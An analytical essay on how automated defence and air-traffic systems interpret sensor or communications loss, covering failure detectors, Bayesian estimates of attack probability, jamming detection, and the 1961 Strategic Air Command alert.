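# Sensor and communications loss mistaken for attack: how automated systems read silence, and how they can be stopped from escalating on it

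## What happens when a system stops hearing from its sensors

Armed forces, air traffic services and nuclear commands rely on sensors and the links that carry their data. Either can fail without reporting the cause. In a military setting, an automated system, or the people who rely on it, may mistake the blackout for an enemy act and respond with force or preparations for force. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. In 1961 American bomber crews went on alert after a relay fault cut their headquarters off from its warning radars. The problem has become more pressing with weapons whose software can act before a person has found out what went wrong.

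Suppose an air-defence battery guards a port. A radar on a hill kilometres away sends the battery an updated picture every few seconds over a data line. One night the updates stop. No fault message arrives, and nobody on the hill answers the telephone. The radar crew may be dead, or the telephone may use the same cable as the data line. The battery's software could leave the last picture on the screen, blank the screen, switch to the battery's own smaller radar, or bring the launchers to a higher state of readiness. The people who wrote the software made that choice months or years earlier, without knowing what would happen on the hill.

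Civil air traffic controllers lost their radar data in 2025. Controllers in Philadelphia guide aircraft in and out of Newark airport using radar data that is processed in New York and sent to them over telecommunications lines, according to public statements by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025). On 28 April the main line failed. The backup "did not kick in like it was designed to do", an FAA official told a Senate panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025), and the controllers could not see the jets for 90 seconds. One source told CNN that copper wiring had failed, and another said that similar outages had happened twice before. When equipment fails like this, the FAA slows the rate of arrivals.

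### From a missing signal to an action

The cases differ a good deal, but the same steps run through them, and most cases stop somewhere along the way:

1. A system expects a signal: a radar update, a reply to a question, an order from headquarters.
2. The signal does not come, and a waiting time runs out. This is the timeout, after which the system treats the missing signal as a loss.
3. Software or a person decides what, or who, caused the loss. This is attribution, and some designs skip it.
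4. The system enters its fallback, which is whatever its designers programmed it to do once it judges an input or link lost.
5. The fallback leads to an action that others can see, such as a radar switching on or a missile leaving its rail.
6. The other side reacts to that action, usually without knowing about the silence behind it.

Silence here means the absence of a signal that a system expects, whatever the cause. It can be hard to recognise, because a working missile-warning radar has nothing to report on an ordinary day and so looks the same as a broken one. Engineers therefore add a heartbeat, a regular signal sent only to show that the sender and the link are working. A missing heartbeat shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the sender or the link failed, or why.

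The timeout is a compromise between detecting a loss quickly and ignoring brief interruptions. According to the FAA, the Philadelphia controllers lost their communications and radar display for about 90 seconds on one day in May 2025 and their radio frequencies for about two seconds on another. A system with a one-second timeout would have declared a loss both times, while one with a two-minute timeout would not have declared either. A battery that expects missiles within minutes cannot wait two minutes, so its crew will have to accept more false alarms about the link.

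In its pure form, a fallback is either fail-safe or fail-deadly. A fail-safe system takes the harmless action, as a railway signal does when it drops to "stop" because its cable has broken. A fail-deadly system retaliates, so that an enemy cannot escape punishment by destroying the headquarters that would order it. For a defensive weapon, holding fire is harmless if the line has merely broken, but may lead to the loss of the port if an attack is under way.

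Much of the design work lies between those two forms. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may take without fresh human input. He wants that set to shrink as soon as links or sensors degrade, but not to nothing. A weapon might lose permission to engage but still be allowed to navigate, keep tracking an object, relay data or return to a designated area.

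A technical failure can become a political one at the last two steps. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas defines escalation as an expansion in the scope or intensity of interactions between states. Raising an alert level also counts, since an opponent can see it and match it. Puscas separates intentional escalation from two unintentional kinds. Escalation is accidental when someone blunders or misuses a weapon, and inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but crosses a line that matters more to the other side than the first state realised.

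A defender who fires because he mistook a dead cable for an attack comes closest to inadvertent escalation, but doesn't fit the category well. He means to fire, and he believes the other side crossed the line first. The opponent knows it did nothing and sees an unprovoked attack. Explaining the mistake afterwards may not help much. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US government insisted it was an accident, but Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate aggression. The Forge, an Australian defence website, uses the case to show how easily one side can mistake the other's error for intent.

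### Unreported losses, reported faults and false detections

An unreported loss is the failure of a sensor or link without any message reporting the failure or its cause. A reported fault is much easier to handle. If a radar transmits a warning that it is overheating and shutting down, the battery crew still loses its radar picture but knows where to start looking for the problem. But the warning usually travels over the same line as the data, so a broken line stops both.

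In a false detection, a sensor shows something that is not there. For example, the Soviet satellite warning system reported American missiles in 1983 that nobody had launched. A crew can test such a report because a real missile should also appear on other sensors and eventually arrive, but a sensor's silence gives them no similar prediction to check.

A single cause can produce both false detections and partial silence. Marqué, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation*, traced radar trouble in several European countries on 4 November 2015 to a burst of radio noise from the Sun at around 1,000 MHz. Secondary radars, which send coded queries to aircraft and listen for the replies, use 1,030 and 1,090 MHz. A Belgian radar showed non-existent aircraft in a line pointing at the Sun, and the control software correctly filtered them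 out. In Sweden, the same kind of false echoes overloaded some stations, which then lost or delayed their tracks, and the authorities cut back air traffic over the south of the country.

### Causes of the same silence

The battery's screen looks the same whichever of these has happened:

- an equipment fault, such as the failed wiring at Newark;
- a power cut at the sensor, at a relay station or at the receiving end;
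- a maintenance error, when a technician unplugs the wrong cable or loads a faulty update;
- weather or solar activity;
- accidental interference from somebody else's transmitter, often a friendly one;
- jamming, which is deliberate radio interference that drowns out a signal;
- a cyberattack on the sensor or on the network that carries its data;
- physical destruction, which an excavator can inflict on a cable as well as a missile can.

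Only jamming and cyberattack require somebody with a purpose, and even then it need not be the enemy whom the battery faces.

A second sensor helps if it does not fail together with the first. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several channels believed to be independent. The Swedish radars were at several sites but still went wrong together, from about 14:19 Universal Time, because they used the same frequency band and were all exposed to the Sun. A coordinated attack would also cause simultaneous trouble at separate sites.

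Some people did take the failure for an attack. The Swedish aviation authority blamed a solar storm at the time, but International Business Times later reported that sources in the Swedish government blamed Russian intelligence for a major cyberattack on the system. The authority's investigation found radio emissions linked to a solar flare. Tripwire's *Sweden's Critical Infrastructure Was Reportedly Attacked by Russian Hackers*, which had repeated the accusation, now opens with a notice of that finding.

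The evidence that the Sun caused the radar trouble is strong. Marqué and colleagues found two spells of especially strong radio emission, each beginning within about five minutes before a spell of radar trouble, and the ghosts lay in the direction of the Sun. But identifying the cause took some work. The flare was of a moderate strength that the Sun reaches or exceeds about 31 times a year, and its X-rays had peaked roughly half an hour before the radars failed. A US Air Force monitoring network recorded only moderate radio levels at all but one of its frequencies. Early press accounts added to the confusion by citing a geomagnetic storm. A battery crew with a timeout of a few seconds cannot do this kind of work before its software moves to the next step.

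### Why a defender suspects an attack

Treating silence as a sign of attack can be reasonable, because a competent attacker may well try to blind the defender first. In 2019, after Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone, the United States responded with cyberattacks on Iranian radar installations and missile batteries, according to The Forge. Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, on nuclear command, control and communications, distinguishes attacks meant to disrupt an enemy's communications from attacks on weapons that disrupt them as a side effect. The defender cannot tell which kind has occurred, but in both cases would be right to think that an attack had begun.

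Waiting is also risky. If the attack is real, the next strike may destroy whatever the defender would have used to respond. How much a silence should change the defender's estimate of the probability of an attack depends heavily on how often the link fails on its own.

Rules of engagement, the directives that set out when forces may fight, leave room for this suspicion. Under the US definitions in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, a unit may defend itself against a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force. It may also defend itself against demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent use of force, so it can respond before any attack lands. Forces at any level of command may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate". A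 commander may therefore count a dead link among those facts, although the definitions do not make it a hostile act in itself. The same blackout may also have cut the commander off from anyone who could advise patience.

Such judgements can rest on weak evidence. Soldiers in Afghanistan killed civilians because they assumed that coming too close to a checkpoint or convoy, running away when international forces approached, or tending an irrigation ditch signalled an imminent threat (Gaston, 2017). Those soldiers could at least see the people they misjudged. A crew with a blank screen has even less to go on, so its judgement depends more on what it already expected.

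### What automation changes

A person who distrusts a blank screen can call the next site, ask about the weather, or wait another minute. Software can also run checks, and run them faster, but only if someone has programmed them. The Belgian filter of 2015 is a modest example of automation responding correctly. The risk grows when software goes from timeout to action without a check, or acts before anyone realizes that the silence needs explaining.

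Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do, once it starts to fail, before a human operator can correct it. That depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for approval before it engages. A supervised one carries on unless the operator intervenes, and a fully autonomous one gives the operator no chance to intervene in time.

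A lost link can change a drone's place in that classification. The operator of a supervised drone intervenes over the link, so if the link fails, the drone becomes fully autonomous in Scharre's sense unless its fallback is to stop. This happens when the drone's information is likely to be at its worst. Scharre also warns that one failure mode can appear in every weapon of the same type at once. A wide-area blackout could easily cause this, because all the weapons would reach the same timeout within seconds of one another.

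Armed forces want autonomy partly for these conditions. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications are denied, but argues that the same advantages carry great risk. In the Modern War Institute piece, Oktenli addresses the obvious military objection to his proposal, which is that if jamming narrows what a weapon may do, the enemy will jam all the time and create a sanctuary. He replies that keeping full authority on degraded evidence only "converts uncertainty into permission". That seems right as an argument about error, but it does not remove the sanctuary, and a commander who accepts the restriction will sometimes lose targets because of it.

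### The public record

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an autonomous system starting a conflict because it mistook silence for an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because military incident files are often secret and few weapons so far have been able to fire without approval while also having a fallback that treats a lost link as hostile. The Forge notes that earlier studies of automated systems and escalation lacked real cases. The cases it adds mostly involve drones being shot down and targets being misidentified.

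Puscas observes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, and that under high tension human decision makers have more often than not looked for a way out. That record therefore depends largely on people who had time to look, and it is little evidence of how safe software that responds automatically would be.

Each known case matches only part of the hazard. At Newark there was a silence but no enemy. In Sweden there was a silence and a false accusation, but the radars were guiding airliners, not missiles. The American alert of 1961 involved nuclear weapons, but people rather than software had to decide what the silence meant. In other cases a weapon kept operating without its operator, or fired on an aircraft that failed to answer, but this did not start a war. Each case provides evidence about some of the steps between a lost signal and an enemy's reaction,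 but whether a machine would go through all of them in a crisis has to be inferred.

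## How much a silence proves

The port battery's software has to decide whether the radar is silent or only late before anyone can ask who silenced it. The software restarts a clock each time a heartbeat arrives, and reports the radar as lost if the clock reaches the timeout. Designers choose very different timeouts for different jobs. Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration*, a manual page for software that spreads data across many computers, gives an example with a heartbeat every 5 seconds and a timeout of 120 seconds, which would be far too long for a battery that expects missiles.

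### Dead or only slow

A timeout is only as reliable as its designers' knowledge of how long messages can take. The extreme case is an asynchronous network, in which a message may take any length of time to arrive and a computer may take any length of time over its next step. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no fixed procedure can guarantee that computers on such a network will agree on even a single yes or no if one of them may stop without warning.

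The proof relies on the fact that a computer on such a network cannot tell a dead neighbour from a slow one. This follows from the proof's assumptions, which rule out synchronised clocks, timeouts and any other way of detecting a death. Suppose one computer's next step would determine the decision. The others must be able to finish without it, because it may be dead. But if it is only slow, they could settle on one answer while its delayed step still leads to the other. Fischer and colleagues showed that messages can always arrive in an order that keeps the decision open for ever.

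According to the paper that proved the theorem, such problems may still have solutions in practice, given realistic assumptions about timing. A cable to a nearby hill, for example, normally delivers its messages within a predictable time. The theorem is more relevant when delays become unpredictable, as they do on a congested or jammed link, which is also when a battery crew most needs to know whether the radar still works.

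In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg accepted that any detector will make mistakes and asked how good it has to be. Each computer keeps a list of others it suspects of having crashed, and can later remove a name. They judge a detector by its completeness, which requires that every crashed computer is eventually suspected, and by its accuracy, which limits how often working computers are suspected. In the version they outline, every computer regularly sends an "is-alive" message to all the others. If a message arrives after its sender has been listed, the receiver removes the name and allows that sender more time in future.

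Their algorithms also limit the harm from a bad detector. If it keeps flagging working computers as suspected failures, the group may never reach a decision, but its members will not reach conflicting ones. An earlier system called Isis instead forced a wrongly suspected computer to crash, which made the suspicion true. Similarly, a commander who answers an imaginary attack with a real one may start the conflict he believed had already begun.

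### Graded suspicion

An ordinary timeout gives a yes or a no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced it with a number, φ, which climbs for as long as the silence lasts:

φ = −log10 P(a working sender leaves a gap longer than this one)

The software uses the intervals between recent heartbeats to estimate the probability that a working sender would leave a gap longer than the present one. If that probability is one in ten, φ is 1. If it is one in a thousand, φ is 3. During a silence, φ rises slowly on a link with irregular delays and quickly on a very regular one. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes a current version for networked software, which sends a heartbeat every second by default.

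A φ of 3 means that a working sender would leave a longer gap one time in a thousand. It does not mean that the sender is 99.9% likely to have crashed, because that probability also depends on how often crashes happen. With ten heartbeats a second, a working sender leaves such a gap about every 100 seconds, or 864 times a day. If the sender crashes once a year, nearly every alarm at that level will be false.

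Hayashibara and colleagues tried their detector on an ordinary internet connection between Switzerland and Japan for a week in April 2004. One computer sent the other more than 5.8 million heartbeats, about ten a second. Neither machine failed, but about 0.4% of the heartbeats never arrived, and the losses tended to come in runs. The longest run was 1,093 heartbeats, so the receiver received nothing from a healthy computer for about two minutes.

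Those runs show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. The average gap that week was 103.9 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 104.1. On a bell curve with those values, a gap of one second should occur less than once in a hundred million billion heartbeats, which gives a φ above 17. But that week had 48 gaps of more than three seconds. Even though the real detector refits its curve to recent heartbeats, a bell curve will still make long gaps look far rarer than they are. So a very high φ shows that the link is behaving unusually, but the probability attached to it is unreliable.

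The graded output is still useful because it lets a system take small steps first. In the paper's example, a master computer hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and only at a high level does it remove the worker from its list. A battery could likewise test the line at a low φ and start its own smaller radar at a higher one. But φ measures only how unusual the gap is, so a cut cable and a jammed radio link can produce the same value.

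### From silence to attack

Suppose that the battery's link really has gone down. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an attack is responsible. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of attack after the silence = odds of attack before it × P(silence if there is an attack) / P(silence if there is none)

The following numbers are illustrative. In any given hour, the chance of an attack on the radar is one in a million, and an attack cuts the link nine times out of ten. The chance that an attack silences the link in a given hour is therefore 0.9 in a million. The link also fails without an attack in one hour out of 1,000, or about nine times a year.

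A silence is then 900 times as likely in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one. The odds of an attack started at one in a million, so the silence raises them to only 0.0009. The probability that the silence means an attack is about 0.09%, or one silence in every 1,100.

Now suppose that a crisis makes attacks a thousand times more likely. The probability that the same silence means an attack rises to about 47%. The rise comes entirely from the crew's belief that war is near, so if that belief is exaggerated, the 47% is too high.

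A crisis may also make innocent failures more common, since units move, set up equipment in a hurry and transmit more. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), a survey of drones that relay radio traffic, lists friendly emitters, ground forces, aircraft and radios mounted side by side as sources of accidental interference. Drones also lose contact when they fly out of range or behind a hill, or when an antenna points the wrong way, according to *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025). If innocent failures became ten times as common, the 47% would drop to about 8%. A crew that combines a wartime estimate of attacks with a peacetime estimate of failures will greatly overestimate the chance that a silence means an attack.

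### Two links that fail together

The obvious remedy is to add a second link. Suppose that each link has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour without an attack, that these failures are independent, and that the chance of an attack cutting both links in that hour is still 0.9 in a million. The chance of both failing in the same hour without an attack is then one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If both go silent, the probability of an attack is therefore about 47%, even in ordinary times.

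That result depends heavily on the two links failing independently. If 5% of innocent failures hit both links, because the links share a power supply or a trench, innocent joint failures happen about 51 times in a million hours, and the probability of an attack falls to about 1.7%.

| Illustrative case | Innocent silences per million hours | Silences from attack per million hours | Chance that a silence means attack |
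|---|---|---|---|
| One link, ordinary times | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| One link, crisis | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| Two independent links, ordinary times | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Two links, 5% of failures shared, ordinary times | about 51 | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| Two links, 5% of failures shared, crisis | about 51 | 900 | 95% |

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Even if only one innocent failure in a thousand hits both links, the 47% for ordinary times drops to 31%. A fraction that small produces only one extra joint failure in about 114 years, so a crew could work with the two links for a whole career, never see them fail together, and wrongly conclude that the links fail independently.

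Engineers do better to check whether the links share cables, power supplies or software. In 1961 the American lines to the warning radars ran through a single relay station, and in May 1967 a solar storm disturbed several warning radars at once.

The last row of the table shows why a joint silence should not always be dismissed. If attacks really have become a thousand times more likely, losing both links is strong evidence of an attack, even if the links share some weaknesses. The loss of only one link probably has an innocent cause if an attack would almost certainly cut both.

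### When a suspicion justifies acting

None of these percentages settles what the crew should do, because that depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of an attack. If the crew acts and there is no attack, it pays the cost of wrong action. If it waits and there is one, it pays the cost of wrong waiting. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_wrong action < p × C_wrong waiting

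which rearranges to

p > C_wrong action / (C_wrong action + C_wrong waiting)

If acting on a false alarm is as bad as waiting through a real attack, the threshold for action is a 50% probability of attack, and the crew should hold back at 47%. If acting on a false alarm is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. For a probability of 0.09% to justify action, waiting through a real attack would have to be more than 1,100 times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

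The harm from waiting when an attack is real includes only the damage that acting now would have prevented. If the battery could fire just as effectively in two minutes, waiting two minutes does almost no harm, even if the port is later destroyed. Planners who count the whole loss of the port against waiting will set the threshold for acting far too low.

Each action has its own threshold for the probability of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting during a real attack does 100 units of harm. Switching on the battery's own radar by mistake does 1 unit, because the crew can switch it off again, so the threshold is about 1%. Firing by mistake does 900 units, so the threshold is 90%. If the probability of attack is 1.7%, the crew should switch on the radar but not fire.

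Reversible steps are low-risk only if the other side treats them as reversible. An opponent that detects the new radar may take it for preparation to fire and raise its own alert, and the decision should account for that reaction. Testing the telephone line is usually a better first step because outsiders can't see it.

Making another observation before deciding can be better than either immediate choice. In the 47% case, with a loss of 100 units for either mistake, a crew that must decide at once should wait, at an expected loss of about 47 units. Suppose it can first run a test that gives a positive result in 80% of attacks and 5% of innocent failures. A positive result raises the probability of an attack to about 94%, and a negative one lowers it to about 16%. If the crew responds only after a positive result, the expected loss falls to about 12 units. It should therefore run the test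 unless the delay would add a loss of more than about 35 units.

Waiting can help distinguish an attack from an innocent outage. If one innocent outage in a hundred lasts longer than ten minutes, while a link cut by an attack always stays down that long, ten minutes of silence multiply the odds of an attack by 100. In the single-link example for ordinary times, the probability rises from 0.09% to about 8%. If the link comes back within ten minutes, the crew can stand down.

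### Telling jamming from a fault

For a radio link, the most useful extra evidence is often the strength of the signal that still reaches the receiver. Xu, Trappe and colleagues tested this in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks* (2005), using small wireless sensors and four kinds of jammer. One transmitted random data constantly, one sent an unbroken stream of normal-looking packets (the small blocks in which networks send data), one switched on and off, and one stayed quiet until it heard another device transmit.

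No single measurement was enough to identify jamming. The constant jammer produced roughly the same average signal strength as a busy legitimate transmitter. How long a device waited for a free channel helped to detect the first two jammers but not the others. Counting lost packets worked better, because about 78% of packets arrived even on a badly congested network, whereas an effective jammer could cut that almost to zero. However, a flat battery in the sender could have the same effect.

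The solution was to combine packet delivery with signal strength. When packets stop arriving, a weak received signal means the sender has probably failed, moved away or gone behind an obstacle, while a strong one means something is transmitting over the packets. Xu and colleagues recorded which combinations occurred without a jammer, then switched the jammers on. The results for all four jammers fell clearly outside the normal range.

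The researchers got this clean separation over distances measured in inches, with a jammer slightly more powerful than the sender. They calculated packet delivery over 200 packets sent at 20 a second, which takes ten seconds. A second version of their test used location instead of signal strength. Packets from nearby devices ought to arrive, so if none did, the receiver would declare itself jammed. The researchers assumed that all the neighbouring devices were extremely unlikely to have failed together. That would be a bad assumption for a military site with one power supply, where a blown transformer would look like jamming.

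Strong received power does not prove hostility either, because it may come from a friendly radio. *HalifaxDT* (2026) uses a computer model of a city's radio conditions to predict the signal a receiver should pick up from legitimate transmitters, then subtracts it and treats the remaining power as a sign of interference. The method requires the location, power and transmitted signal of every legitimate transmitter, so an unlisted friendly one would still show up as interference.

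Detectors also differ in how much interference they count as normal. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), on interference with satellite navigation, notes that no threshold for jamming is universally accepted and that manufacturers set their warning flags by different criteria. One receiver on a vehicle could therefore flag jamming when another does not. In *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025), the software declares jamming when the average share of corrupted data blocks passes a limit. As with longer timeouts, averaging over more blocks reduced false alarms but made short bursts of jamming harder to catch.

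Signal strength is no help in diagnosing a broken cable. A technician can find the break by sending a pulse down the cable and timing the echo, but the location alone doesn't show whether an excavator or a saboteur caused it. The cause of a computer fault is even harder to establish. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of solar panels, batteries and other small sources on the electricity grid, reports that anomaly-detection software can show that something is wrong without showing what caused it. Power companies therefore have analysts compare electrical measurements with computer logs, largely by hand. The paper describes a way to automate part of this work, tested on five cases, too few to give an error rate. Even after a cyberattack is confirmed, it can take months to establish who ordered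 it.

### How often the detectors are wrong

The best recent figures on jamming come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity*, Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil (2026) compared their detector with machine-learning models on eight recordings from a 5G test network, about 25 hours in total. Their detector uses statistical rules. It can work without labelled examples of jamming and improve its settings once it has some. They trained the machine-learning models either on part of the recording being tested or on the other seven.

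The table gives their average results. The last column is an illustrative Bayes' rule calculation for a network where one sample in 1,000 is jammed.

| Detector | Jammed samples detected | Normal samples wrongly flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical rules, no labelled examples | 97.1% | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Statistical rules, tuned on labelled examples | 99.2% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
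| Best machine-learning classifier, same recording | 89.0% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Best machine-learning classifier, other recordings | 96.6% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

All four detection methods did well on the test network, where jamming was frequent, but more than 95% of their alarms would be false on a network where jamming is rare. The machine-learning figures are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of five classifiers scored best on the test data.

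Some methods did far worse than their averages on the hardest recording, in which the jamming bursts varied randomly in length. The best classifier trained on part of that recording detected only 29% of the jammed samples, and the best deep-learning model detected 47%. The statistical rules, which used no labelled examples, detected 96%. An enemy is unlikely to use only the burst lengths found in the training data.

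Gopal and colleagues argue that in military use a missed jamming event can matter more than a false alarm. That is reasonable if an alarm makes a radio change frequency, which does little harm. If the alarm raises a weapon's readiness, a false one is much more dangerous, and a detector that flags 17.6% of normal samples would be a poor choice.

*Q-TRACE* (2026) reports how detectors respond to innocent faults on links that send encryption keys as faint pulses of light. An eavesdropper on such a link disturbs the signal. The researchers simulated ordinary faults that dimmed the light by up to about half. Three detectors trained on normal operation raised false alarms on 4.0%, 12.0% and 12.8% of the faulty links. The researchers' own test, based on the physics of the link, raised none.

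This is encouraging, but it would not help the port battery much. The test avoids false alarms by ignoring loss of light and looking for other signs of tampering, but an attacker who only wants to black out a link causes that same loss. The test also detected only 32% of attacks on long links, where less light arrives even without an attack.

### When the data are missing for a reason

A trained classifier has particular trouble with silence because the gaps in its data are rarely random. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on what the value would have been. For example, the more heavily a receiver is jammed, the fewer measurements get through, so the record is thinnest for the strongest attacks.

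The NIST detector treats a gap in measurements as evidence of an attack. Strong jamming sometimes stopped the receiver from completing any measurements, which never happened on the test network in normal operation. The software therefore flags every sample with a measurement count of zero, whatever its other rules indicate. That is sensible on a network where only jamming causes gaps. In the field, a broken receiver or a crashed program may also produce a count of zero, and the software would report an attack. The test recordings suggested that the probability of a gap without an attack is zero, and under Bayes' rule that figure makes a single gap enough to prove an attack.

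Filling the gaps can cause the opposite error, in which the classifier misses a real attack. Programmers often replace a missing measurement with the last good value or an average, so the classifier receives normal-looking numbers while the link is down. If programmers instead delete incomplete records before training, they remove many of the worst attacks, and the classifier learns mainly from the mild ones.

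More data may not fix this. Ahsan and colleagues note that failures are infrequent, so collections of faults and attacks are small and unbalanced, and that some faults go undetected. Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues (2025) complain in *JamShield* that jamming detectors often rely on simulated data, and they recorded their own over the air. A military test team could go further and pull plugs, cut power and crash receivers during the recording, so that the training data includes innocent gaps as well as hostile ones. It could also include some failures without a known cause and train the classifier to output "unknown" for them. The battery's fallback would then need an entry for that output.

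## Two American blackouts, 1961 and 1965

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, lost contact with its missile-warning radars and air-defence headquarters at the same time. Its commander, General Thomas Power, sent armed bombers to their runways before anyone knew the cause. The public learned of the alert about four months later, when the *Washington Star* published a detailed account, *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962).

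### Four minutes in Omaha

At about 5 a.m. the officers on duty in SAC's underground command post near Omaha, Nebraska, saw lights on a signal board indicating trouble with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a new chain of radars in the far north built to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. The lights could mean that an enemy had destroyed the radar stations, a logical first move in a massive attack. Soviet missiles could land in the United States within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. The crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the Wall in August, was at its height.

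The officers told Power and tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead. Air Defense Command shared an operations centre with NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command.

Power had two possible explanations, a Soviet attack or an equipment fault, and they looked equally unlikely. American intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations for a strike. It also believed that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States, and would be destroyed if it attacked. A fault seemed unlikely because engineers had duplicated the circuits so thoroughly that, in theory, SAC could not lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same time.

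He picked up a red telephone connected to every SAC base in the world and ordered all bombers on alert to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. The hydrogen bombs were already on board, and each crew had its list of targets. Officers in the command post prepared for war while also looking for a defect in their communications equipment.

The links came back after slightly more than four minutes. The radars were unharmed and nobody had attacked Colorado Springs, but SAC let the bombers keep preparing as a precaution. The whole alert force, half of SAC's bombers, was ready for take-off twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order, at least eight minutes after the silence ended. Power then returned it to routine alert.

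### Whether Power moved too soon

The timing makes Power's order fairly easy to defend. The radar network's designers expected it to provide at least 15 minutes of warning. If he had waited until the four-minute silence ended, the last bombers would have been ready about 16.5 minutes after it began. He also could not count on his crews being ready in 12.5 minutes, as they were, because their target was 15 minutes and some SAC officers had doubted that half the force could meet it.

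SAC also had reason to expect an attack on its communications. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that by the end of 1960 the command still considered its communications and control systems highly vulnerable. An enemy who knew this might well have attacked them first.

The taxiing bombers were also still several steps from attacking. According to Fryklund, even if Power had ordered them into the air, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed. Military and civilian leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending that order. Because the bombers were fail-safe in this way, the first steps of an alert were much less dangerous than they would have been with missiles, which nobody could recall.

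The order looks worse from the Soviet side. Anyone watching an American base would have seen bombers rushing to the runway during the Berlin crisis, and could not have known about a fault in Colorado. Soviet commanders could reasonably have raised their own alert, which the Americans could then have taken as confirmation of an attack. Fryklund reports no Soviet reaction, but his account depended on American officials who wanted to stress that the safeguards had worked. They had kept the episode secret partly because they feared that the public would think the country had nearly gone to war over an error.

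### Four routes to one headquarters

The engineers had some basis for their confidence in the circuits. Ray's Air Defense Command history, *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, describes two separate routes to Colorado Springs from each of the two radar stations then working, at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. The scatter radio in the table bounced signals off the lower atmosphere to reach stations beyond the horizon.

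| Radar station | First part of the route | Onward to Colorado Springs | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule | Submarine cable to Newfoundland | Commercial microwave links through eastern Canada, New York, Georgia and Texas | 1960 |
| Thule | Scatter radio to Baffin Island and Labrador | Commercial circuits overland | 15 September 1961 |
| Clear | Microwave links along the Alaska Highway | Edmonton, Lethbridge and Montana | 31 August 1961 |
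| Clear | Microwave and scatter radio to south-eastern Alaska, then submarine cable to Washington state | Commercial telephone circuits through California | 30 June 1961 |

Fishing trawlers cut submarine cables during the system's early years, but the second route meant that Thule could lose one link to a trawler and stay in contact. The station also had some emergency facilities in case both regular routes failed.

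None of this protected the last stretch, from Colorado to Nebraska. A computer in Colorado Springs processed the radar data and sent nearly all of it, including each radar's operating status, to displays at SAC and in the Pentagon. A break between Colorado Springs and Omaha could therefore darken SAC's display while all four routes from the Arctic were still working.

The same failure could also cut the telephone. SAC's officers took the dead line to Colorado Springs as a second sign of trouble, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes the alert to the low probability of losing contact with both the radar site and Colorado Springs at once. But if the radar data and the telephone calls travelled through the same equipment, the second loss added very little evidence, because it was likely once the first had happened.

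Fryklund's explanation supports this reading. The lines that were supposed to back one another up all ran together at one point, and the trouble occurred there. By the time he wrote, SAC had separated them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, following Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013), adds that AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were redundant when they were not. Power was weighing the chance of an attack against a chance of innocent failure that someone else had badly underestimated, as in the case of the two links in one trench.

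A better diagram of the circuits would have helped more than another circuit of the same kind. Officers could also have checked what the radars had detected just before they went silent. A long-range missile on its way to Thule would probably have crossed the station's own beams first, so a sudden silence with no earlier detection pointed somewhat towards a fault. It did not rule out an attack, because the radars could not yet be relied on to track missiles from submarines, and sabotage would have produced no track at all. Ray also mentions a gap in low-altitude coverage between Greenland and England.

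The Pentagon's displays were another possible check. If they still showed normal data from Thule and Clear, the fault had to lie on SAC's side of Colorado Springs. A call to Washington would have been useful only if it did not depend on the same relay point.

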